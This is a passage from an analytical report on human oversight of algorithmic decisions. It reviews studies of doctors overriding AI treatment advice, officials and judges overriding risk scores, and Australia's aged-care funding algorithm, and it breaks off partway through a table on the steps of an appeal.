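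Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to prevent doctors from relying too heavily on automated advice with a warning. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice for that patient. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. The group shown the accuracy figure and rating scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

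That is a useful improvement from a cheap measure. The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light showed the average rating from three other language models, so it would not help if all three made the same mistake as the first model. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, and doctors may pay less attention to red lights if most are false alarms.

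Another common suggestion is for doctors to make their own assessment before they see the advice. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommend this, along with a "time-out" whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. However, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped most before doctors had formed a hypothesis, and very little afterwards. Delaying the advice to protect doctors from bad recommendations may therefore also make them less likely to use good ones.

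### How advice changes sepsis treatment

Before the simulation, Nagendran and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in 2023 with real recommendations from the AI Clinician, the learned sepsis policy. 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patient cases on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggestion, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the measurements that most influenced it.

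| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are average differences, in either direction, from the doses prescribed without advice. They were statistically significant for the AI suggestions but not for other doctors' doses. Doctors with long experience or a sceptical attitude to AI followed it about as closely as others did. Nobody knows the best doses for these patients, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions.

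Advice did not always make treatment more uniform. Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than usual, but varied more when it was higher, perhaps because some doctors followed the increase and others refused. Suggesting a higher dose could therefore make a patient's treatment depend even more on which doctor was on duty.

Sivaraman and colleagues could judge the quality of decisions in their experiment on complex sepsis cases, published in October 2026. They first checked their AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical-care doctors to make six complex decisions with the system's advice.

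Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time. They would have chosen it only 31.8 per cent of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Doctors who saw less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment only 42.9 per cent of the time. The researchers think a weak recommendation prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment and then improve on the advice.

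This is the most encouraging result for overrides, because the doctors corrected realistic errors in difficult cases. It also suggests that counting acceptances and rejections misses part of the effect of advice, since a doctor can reject a recommendation and still make a better decision because of it. However, the comparison does not prove that the advice helped, because the 31.8 per cent is the score of the AI's advice, not of doctors working without it.

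In interviews for the 2023 study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, intensive-care clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) then observed six intensive-care teams and asked 25 doctors to think aloud while using several designs. They report that no hospital had adopted a system recommending sepsis treatment, because of concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. Doctors valued information that was new to them and helped with a part of the decision where they had discretion.

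In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians discussed where they would want AI help with a sepsis patient. They were sceptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids, and more receptive to advice on later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Five clinicians are too few to represent the profession, but their preference makes sense because experts need little help with easy cases. However, the advice that Sivaraman and colleagues tested was weakest in complex cases.

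### Dosing systems with real patients

No randomised trial has tested a learned sepsis policy on patients, according to Nguyen and colleagues' review of May 2026. Insulin dosing is further ahead. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a machine-learning system in three Chinese hospitals, though it does not describe the system as reinforcement learning. The trial assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to doses recommended by the system or chosen by senior specialists. Every morning, doctors reviewed the system's doses for the next 24 hours and could change them.

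Over five days, patients in the system's group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the specialists' group. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could rule out the system being worse by more than 6 percentage points, the limit they had set. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations (98.9 per cent). If they had rejected safe advice as often as the doctors in the sepsis simulation did, they would have turned down about 220. The high rate may mean that almost every dose was sound, which the glucose results support, but it could equally mean that doctors had stopped checking, since even an inattentive doctor would accept a good recommendation. The trial does not show how they would have responded to a bad one. It also excluded patients with infections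 or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom a doctor's knowledge of the individual case may matter most.

The evidence for policies trained by reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) describes GLUCOSE, an insulin-dosing policy trained on the records of 5,228 patients. Its average dosing error in internal tests was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians. On external data, the gap was smaller, with errors of 1.90 units for GLUCOSE and 2.24 for clinicians. In later comparisons, GLUCOSE matched or exceeded senior clinicians on safety and acceptability. These results are good evidence that the policy can recommend sensible doses, but they don't show what happens when a busy doctor has to approve them.

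Future trials could learn more about oversight by recording why doctors disagree and what happens next. The pilot of the dosing tool CURATE.AI described in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (2026) recorded whether the doctor agreed with the tool at each of up to four clinic visits. But if a doctor changed another drug for the same condition, the patient left this phase of the study because the tool needed recalibrating. The later record would therefore miss some of the most informative decisions, in which a doctor thought the whole treatment needed to change.

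### Advice that is better than usual care

A policy can improve on usual care only if it sometimes recommends something a competent doctor would not have done. To the doctor, such a recommendation can look just like an error. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the advice leads to better outcomes on average but is occasionally wrong, and the doctor cannot see why it differs from normal practice.

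The experiment counted a dose as unsafe if it was extreme and most clinicians would consider it inappropriate. This definition is sound for gross overdoses, and there is little alternative when nobody knows the best treatment. But it measures how well doctors recognise a departure from accepted practice. If an unusual dose would have saved the patient, it would still have counted as unsafe, and a doctor who stopped it would have been marked correct.

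Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are unusual. Of these, 90 are better than the doctor's plan and worth 1 point of benefit each, and 10 are harmful. The other 900 match the doctor's plan and make no difference, so the results depend on how doctors respond to the unusual ones.

| Response to unusual advice | Net benefit if each error costs 5 points | Net benefit if each error costs 20 points |
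|---|---|---|
| Follow all of it | 40 | −110 |
| Reject all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Reject 83% of both the better and the harmful advice | 7 | −19 |
| Reject 83% of the harmful and 29% of the better advice | 55 | 30 |

If doctors reject good and harmful advice equally often, they only shrink the policy's effect. A gain of 40 becomes a gain of 7, and a loss of 110 becomes a loss of 19. To turn a loss into a gain, they have to reject harmful advice more often than good advice. The last row assumes that they tell the two apart as well as in the simulation, which is optimistic because the safe doses there were not designed to be surprising. Doctors would probably reject more than 29 per cent of good advice that looked wrong to them.

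Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a doctor's rejection of a recommendation. According to Singh and colleagues, much of the research on learned treatment policies treats a doctor's departure from the policy as evidence that the doctor erred. Their own proposal to learn from overrides assumes instead that the policy erred, so a policy could lose its best advice if doctors kept rejecting it as unfamiliar.

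### Whether explanations help

There is little evidence so far that explaining a policy's treatment recommendations helps doctors tell whether an unusual dose is an insight or a mistake. In the 2023 experiment, listing the most influential measurements did not make the AI's suggestions more persuasive, and doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

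The simulation showed doctors four explanations at once: the measurements that mattered most, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the gap in expected return between the recommended dose and the alternatives, and the most influential past patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 19 doctors with usable recordings looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more, so hospitals should not choose explanations by asking doctors which ones they like.

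Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about diagnosis. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a since-surpassed language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to spot the model's errors.

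Their figures for wrong diagnoses do not support that explanation very well.

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. They did better with it mainly because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, and because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 against 75 per cent). An analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but this format had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

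The list of five diagnoses had the worst result, although it resembles how doctors normally reason. Radiologists usually followed its first suggestion even when it was wrong. A list of plausible options can seem complete and discourage people from thinking of others. The same could happen with a list of near-equivalent drug doses, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Better explanations may not be enough for doctors to judge unusual advice correctly. Several doctors in the 2023 experiment complained that the measurements on the AI's list made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't see, but doctors are least likely to believe an explanation based on such a pattern. An explanation based on familiar physiology will be more convincing, whether or not the advice is right. Doctors also cannot detect an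 error in the policy's model from an expected return or predicted mortality calculated by that same model.

Evidence from outside the model is more useful. The best reason to follow advice that looks wrong is a randomised trial in which patients did better under the policy than under usual care. Promising results from past records are not enough. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it. Until a policy has passed a randomised trial, a competent doctor who is surprised by a recommended dose has a good enough reason to stop it.

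After a successful trial, surprise alone is a weaker reason for doctors to reject a policy's recommendation. They should still stop a dose that is dangerously extreme, or one that ignores something the policy could not know, such as a heart condition missing from the record. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training doctors with simulations that include deliberately wrong recommendations, but doctors who practise only on those may learn to reject anything unfamiliar. The simulations should also include unusual recommendations that trials have shown to be right.

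## Whether officials correct automated decisions

Many governments let their agencies use automated decisions on condition that an official can overrule them. Officials, more than doctors, have to treat people in the same position alike, but an override can give two people with the same needs different results. Field studies of child-protection workers and judges show that some officials make better decisions than a risk score and others make worse ones. In Australian home care, by contrast, a formula has set older people's funding since November 2025, and the assessors who interview them may not change the result. All of these systems are one-off risk scores or hand-written rules, not learned policies.

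### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should stop counting on human oversight to make algorithms safe. By oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. The argument has four steps:

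1. Governments treat oversight as the condition that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green collected 41 policy documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress officials' discretion or require their involvement to be "meaningful".
2. People are bad at the task. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that they cannot reliably do any of the things these policies ask of them.
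3. The errors and biases that oversight was meant to stop therefore still reach the public.
4. The requirement makes matters worse, because it gives everyone a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt a faulty tool without defending it, and the blame for a bad decision falls on the junior official who approved it.

The survey is good evidence for the first step. The second depends on what "reliably" means. An official who catches half of a tool's errors is not reliable, but still prevents much harm if they leave the correct results alone. The fourth step also assumes that agencies would have rejected or repaired these tools if they had been unable to point to a human check. That is plausible, but a survey of policy documents cannot establish it.

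Green's proposed alternative, "institutional oversight", would still allow both algorithms and human oversight. It has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the tool improves officials' decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human check. Second, the agency publishes the justification, and cannot start using the tool until the public has reviewed and approved it.

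Such a review would have more power than Amsterdam's residents' council, which could only advise the city to stop its welfare risk score. The best evidence about oversight comes from watching officials use a tool on real cases, but an agency cannot do that until it has permission to use the tool. Pilots could supply some of that evidence if they were approved separately.

### Child-protection hotlines

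The most encouraging field evidence against Green's second step comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculates from the family's administrative records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

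For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners had done, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners had not been told which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. They may have recognised the errors because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history.

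This is better evidence about oversight than most experiments provide, because the errors were real and the screeners did not know they would be studied. But the study measured how often screeners followed the score, not whether children were safer. The errors also came from bad inputs, which someone with access to the records can notice. Errors would be harder to catch if the model gave the wrong weight to correct inputs.

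Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed screeners for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Following the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The screeners' actual decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the score leaves out.

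The comparison is with a hypothetical policy of always following the score, which the county never had. A smaller disparity also does not prove that individual decisions were better, and the effect on predictive accuracy was less clear. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that a person who sees a biased score will simply pass the bias on.

In a more recent field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether child-protection teams saw an algorithm's risk score when they decided which reports to investigate. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when the teams had the score. The trial compared decisions made with the score to decisions made without it, so it supports using a score as advice but cannot show how much of the benefit came from the teams' freedom to disagree with it.

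### Judges and risk scores

US judges often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and offers a simple model of overrides. The tool predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The judge uses those facts and other relevant ones that the tool lacks, but is also influenced by noise, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. An override improves the prediction when the additional facts help more than the noise hurts.

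The tools are only moderately accurate. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covers six instruments used before trial and reports "area under the curve" values between 0.64 and 0.73. A value of 0.70 means that the tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher risk than a randomly chosen defendant who did not 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A judge with good additional information should be able to predict reoffending more accurately than these tools.

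Most officials apparently do not correct automated decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come back to court, so the study compared judges who received similar cases but released people at different rates. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

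The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. In a court with 50 judges like those studied, removing the override would improve the decisions of about 45 and worsen those of about five. Letting only those five keep the override would be better still, but the court would need many cases from each judge to tell skill from luck.

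This is strong support for Green's second step, but it judges every override by a single objective, which can mislead. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high risk scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges kept showing leniency to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. A young offender may also be less to blame, which is a long-standing reason for a lighter sentence. The judges were pursuing an aim that the score does not measure, so their leniency does not show that they predicted badly. A legislature that dislikes the result should change the sentencing rules instead of blaming the judges' forecasts.

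In a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a risk tool's recommendation in about half of the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made. These results conflict with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, but they come from one county and a different tool. Together the two studies suggest that the value of an override depends heavily on the judge and the tool.

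Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, partly because judges override them so often. There is still little evidence about which overrides help. Frequent overrides count against Green's argument in one respect, because judges who ignore a tool are not showing automation bias, but they would support it if most of them were mistakes.

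### How Australia's tool sets home-care funding

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has no such overrides for ongoing home support. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a "rules-based algorithm" that sorts older people into funding levels. According to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026), the government launched it in July 2024. It became decisive on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the new Support at Home programme took effect.

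An assessor first interviews the person and enters the answers, using up to 11 standard clinical questionnaires on subjects such as memory, mobility and depression. The software then works out a classification. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe a calculation in three layers:

1. What the person can and cannot do.
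2. How well the person's needs are already being met. Two people who both need help to shower could get different results if one of them has a daughter who provides it.
3. "Compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support. The software uses regression equations for this layer, meaning formulas that give each factor a numerical weight.

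An official called an assessment delegate then issues the formal decision. The decision letter states the person's classification and quarterly budget, according to the department's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2026). The programme has eight ongoing classifications, with budgets that ranged from about $11,000 to $78,000 a year when it began. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

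The aged-care rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the regression equations. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Regression models can in general be examined, since anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, but an older person or assessor who had only the published rules could not repeat it.

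### Why assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the new system began. The department's papers show that in mid-October 2025 officials were still discussing scenarios in which an assessor might depart from the result, and one warned that the draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department published the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect.

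The "authority issue" was a legal one. Under the Act, a delegate has to classify people according to criteria in the rules. Section 81-10 of those rules defines the criteria for each level, and the department concluded that it does not allow an ongoing classification different from the tool's. An assessor may not, for example, move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department blacked out most of the legal discussion in the papers it released, so outsiders cannot assess the advice. Even if the advice was right, it explains only why officials could not offer an override under the existing rules, which the government could have changed.

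Assessors may still depart from the tool to recommend short-term care, such as help for people at the end of life, or a place in a residential home. The department also ruled out overrides for First Nations people, but told assessors to consider culturally appropriate questionnaires. The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who uses it has to give a reason. The department said it would monitor use of the button and raise improper use with assessment organisations through its contract management. Those organisations have good reason to comply, because they hold five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

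Assessors still have some discretion under the ban because they decide how to record what they see. An assessor who thinks the result will be too low may be tempted to score a borderline answer more severely. Insulin-pump users do much the same when, to avoid an unwanted dose, they don't enter carbohydrates they have eaten. A hidden override is worse than an open one because it leaves no record of the reason and puts false information into the data that the department uses to refine the formula.

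### The government's case and its evidence

The government's main argument is that a fixed formula treats people with the same needs the same way. Aged-care funding is limited, so if a generous assessor gives one person more, less remains for others. The department says in its papers that the algorithm allocates money "consistently" according to clinical need. Consistency is a benefit, since nobody's care should depend on which assessor they get. But a consistent formula can still place everyone with a certain illness too low.

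Aged Care Minister Sam Rae has also argued that the new system is fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. According to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he said the median wait for an assessment was under a month, compared with up to ten months before. This compares a typical wait now with the longest waits then. The Australian National Audit Office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding assessments in hospital, so the real improvement is probably much smaller. Shorter waits for assessments also don't justify the ban on overrides, which applies after the assessment.

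The department cites about 22,000 trials of the tool's questions as evidence of its accuracy. These were 22,002 assessments from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, and the department used the data to build the classification system. The pilot therefore shows that assessors could use the questions on a large scale, but not that the finished formula gives people the right budget. Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the algorithm itself had no trial before the rollout. This is compatible with the department's statement, which is only about the questions.

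The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the pilot data for the department. Its opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions in 2024–25 without determining them. Taylor Fry called such a period "prudent" before full implementation, and considered it important that a person might still make the final decision. The review's scope did not include whether the system would be good enough to work without that person.

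Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3 per cent of people in the pilot, at most about 660, completed each questionnaire on incontinence or depression. Most of the others probably did not meet the criteria for being asked. Assessors also rarely used the memory questionnaires in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. The formula may therefore be less reliable for people with these conditions, although the department later revised it using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25.

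### The critics' case

Critics say Australia's aged care assessment tool often rates people's needs too low. *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026), from the aged-care news site HelloCare, cites people in their 90s whom the system told to wait a year, and a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait. Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, so the industry has a financial interest in the dispute. Even if every example is accurate, the examples don't show how common errors are.

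The clearest pattern is that the tool underestimated the urgency of cases of motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow and breathe within a few years. A person who can still walk at the interview may need a wheelchair before the money arrives, and a trained assessor can predict this. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. Liao quotes an opposition senator, Anne Ruston, who called this a confession. The government was at least admitting that the formula missed something clinicians knew.

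Another criticism, made in an analysis in Aged Care Insite, is that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. If each questionnaire had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, someone who took all 11 would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95¹¹). But most people take only some of them, one wrong answer may not change the funding level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The analysis's stronger criticism is that no study has tested how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need.

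### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
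| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Result not published | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The department changed 132 of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed (59 per cent), or 22 per cent of all finalised requests. The higher figure better measures how often reviewers change a decision when they reach a conclusion on the decision itself, though the missing 65 could raise or lower that figure. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got what they wanted informally and others may have given up or died.

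Neither percentage is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, while many people with a wrong result never ask, particularly if they are frail or have dementia. The minister expected about half a million assessments this year. At that pace, there would have been about 290,000 in the seven months to early June, which means roughly one review request for every 300 assessments. The sharp rise in requests since 2024–25 is a warning sign, but the law, the programme and the amount of publicity changed at the same time.

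A successful review may not show that the formula was wrong, either. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same criteria as the original delegate, so many of the 132 changes may have resulted from missing or mistaken answers. The department had a separate process for correcting such mistakes, which a delegate had to start within 42 days. The government changed the correction rules in June 2026, but HelloCare considered the change inadequate. Correcting an answer does not help someone whose answers are accurate but whose illness the formula handles badly.

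### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the problem if it did not examine the algorithm itself.

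The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not replace a result even when they considered it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers produced results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scandal. The Weekly Times adds that the department introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

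According to the report, the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Trying to reproduce them would be a good test of the official's claim, a year earlier, that the algorithm was not a black box. The Ombudsman also noted that the 22,000 trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

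The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that the department gave people too little protection against errors, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. MND Australia's warning was therefore partly justified. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. The review could measure the tool's accuracy by having several clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results.

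Green's argument applies here even though Australia's rules took away the official's power to correct the tool. The minister still defended the system on the ground that there had "always been human oversight", because a person conducts every assessment. An interviewer who enters answers and cannot change the result oversees very little, but the claim of oversight still reassures people. Green's first stage would also have helped, since the department would have had to produce its evidence for running the tool without an override before using it on anyone.

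### Override or escalation

The Senate had already voted on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, passing a bill sponsored by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill had not become law by the time of the Ombudsman's report. On the morning of the vote, Rae announced a more limited concession that will let an assessment organisation escalate a case to the department, as "system governor", if it thinks the tool cannot capture someone's needs. Parliament has since legislated for this route, which opens on 11 January 2027.

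| Arrangement | When someone can depart from the tool | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rules since November 2025 | Only for short-term or residential care | Assessor and assessment delegate |
| Senate bill | The tool has understated a person's needs or priority | Qualified assessor |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Assessment delegate |
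| Route from January 2027 | Complex conditions that the tool cannot properly assess | Department's delegate, on the assessor's advice |

The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but only "noted" the one for an override. Rae rightly called escalation and override "importantly different". Escalation keeps the decision with a small number of officials, which limits the cost and should make exceptions more consistent. But it adds a step for people who may have little time, and it leaves out anyone whose condition is ordinary but whose result is wrong. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people who use aged care, called escalation "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and a clear way to appeal.

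The Senate bill has the opposite weakness. According to Aged Care Insite, it would let an assessor step in when the tool has rated someone's needs too low. If assessors can only raise ratings, every mistaken override adds to spending, and no override can save money by lowering a rating that was too high.

In late November a Senate committee supported the critics. Its interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The inquiry covers the whole programme, including prices, hardship and the effect on hospitals, according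 to the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* page. That breadth is useful because a low priority rating is only one cause of a long wait, and an override cannot help if there are too few funded places.

### When discretion corrects errors

Whether an override would improve Australian decisions depends on the share of people the formula places wrongly, which nobody has measured. Suppose that assessors can raise a result, and that they do so for 60 per cent of the people the formula has placed too low and for some people it has placed correctly. Out of 1,000 people, the results would be as follows.

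| Placed too low by the formula | Correct results that assessors wrongly raise | Wrong results without an override | Wrong results with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 130 |
| 100 | 3% | 100 | 67 |
| 300 | 10% | 300 | 190 |

In the first row, which gives the strongest support to the government's case, assessors correct 60 errors and create 90 new ones. If each raise costs $8,000 a year, $720,000 a year goes to people who already had the right budget. Two people to whom the formula gave the same, correct budget would also have an 18 per cent chance of ending up with different ones (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But leaving someone without enough care is worse than giving someone too much. If it is three times as bad, the override reduces total harm from 300 to 210 and is worth having even in the first row.

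The field studies help predict which row an agency will be in. Officials tend to correct errors when they have relevant information that the tool lacks, as Allegheny's screeners did when the software had the family's history wrong. An assessor who sees a patient with motor neurone disease weaken from week to week also has such information. Officials tend to add inconsistency when they react to a vivid detail or give extra weight to a fact that the tool has already counted, as most of the bail judges seem to have done. When officials override a tool because they disagree with its aim, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants, the agency should settle the aim openly so that the result does not depend on who hears the case.

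For Australia, this favours an override that is broader than the January route but still has conditions. An assessor should have to name the fact that the formula missed, and a second clinician could approve the change within a few days. Urgent cases should not wait for that approval, because a few weeks of unnecessary care does far less harm than a death on the waiting list. There is less reason to let assessors move people between neighbouring funding levels on a general impression, since two competent assessors could easily disagree. The department should also compare how often assessors depart from the tool and review their reasons. If several assessors keep naming the same missing fact, the department should add it to the formula, which would also help people whose assessors did not notice it.

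## How a person contests an individual decision

When no official corrects an automated decision, the person affected has to challenge it. People in Idaho and Arkansas sued when their home care was cut. Both states used formulas to set that care under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither formula was a learned policy, but both states reassessed people every year, so each person faced a series of decisions.

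### Explanation, recourse and contestability

An agency can explain a decision without giving anyone the means to challenge it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who is told "your risk score was 0.73". That person cannot check the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Contestability concerns a past decision that may be wrong. With recourse, the person accepts the decision and learns what to change to get a better one next time.

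Recourse, or changing one's circumstances to get a different decision, suits a loan applicant, who can pay off a debt and apply again. It can be absurd in home care, where an explanation might read, "You would have received ten more hours if you could not feed yourself." That may be true, but nobody should act on it. However, someone who cannot feed herself could use this explanation to contest the decision, because it shows that the assessor recorded the wrong answer.

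Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they ask only for the weaker kind. This is sensible, since the agency usually holds the records that would prove an error.

### What an appeal needs

Stewart's taxonomy of five "contestation failures" covers every step of an appeal except learning that there was a decision.

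| Step | What happens if it is missing | Stewart's term |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person doesn't know there is anything to challenge | None |
| Reasons | The person knows the result but not why | Opacity |
| Data | The person cannot check whether the reasons are true | Explanation without evidence |
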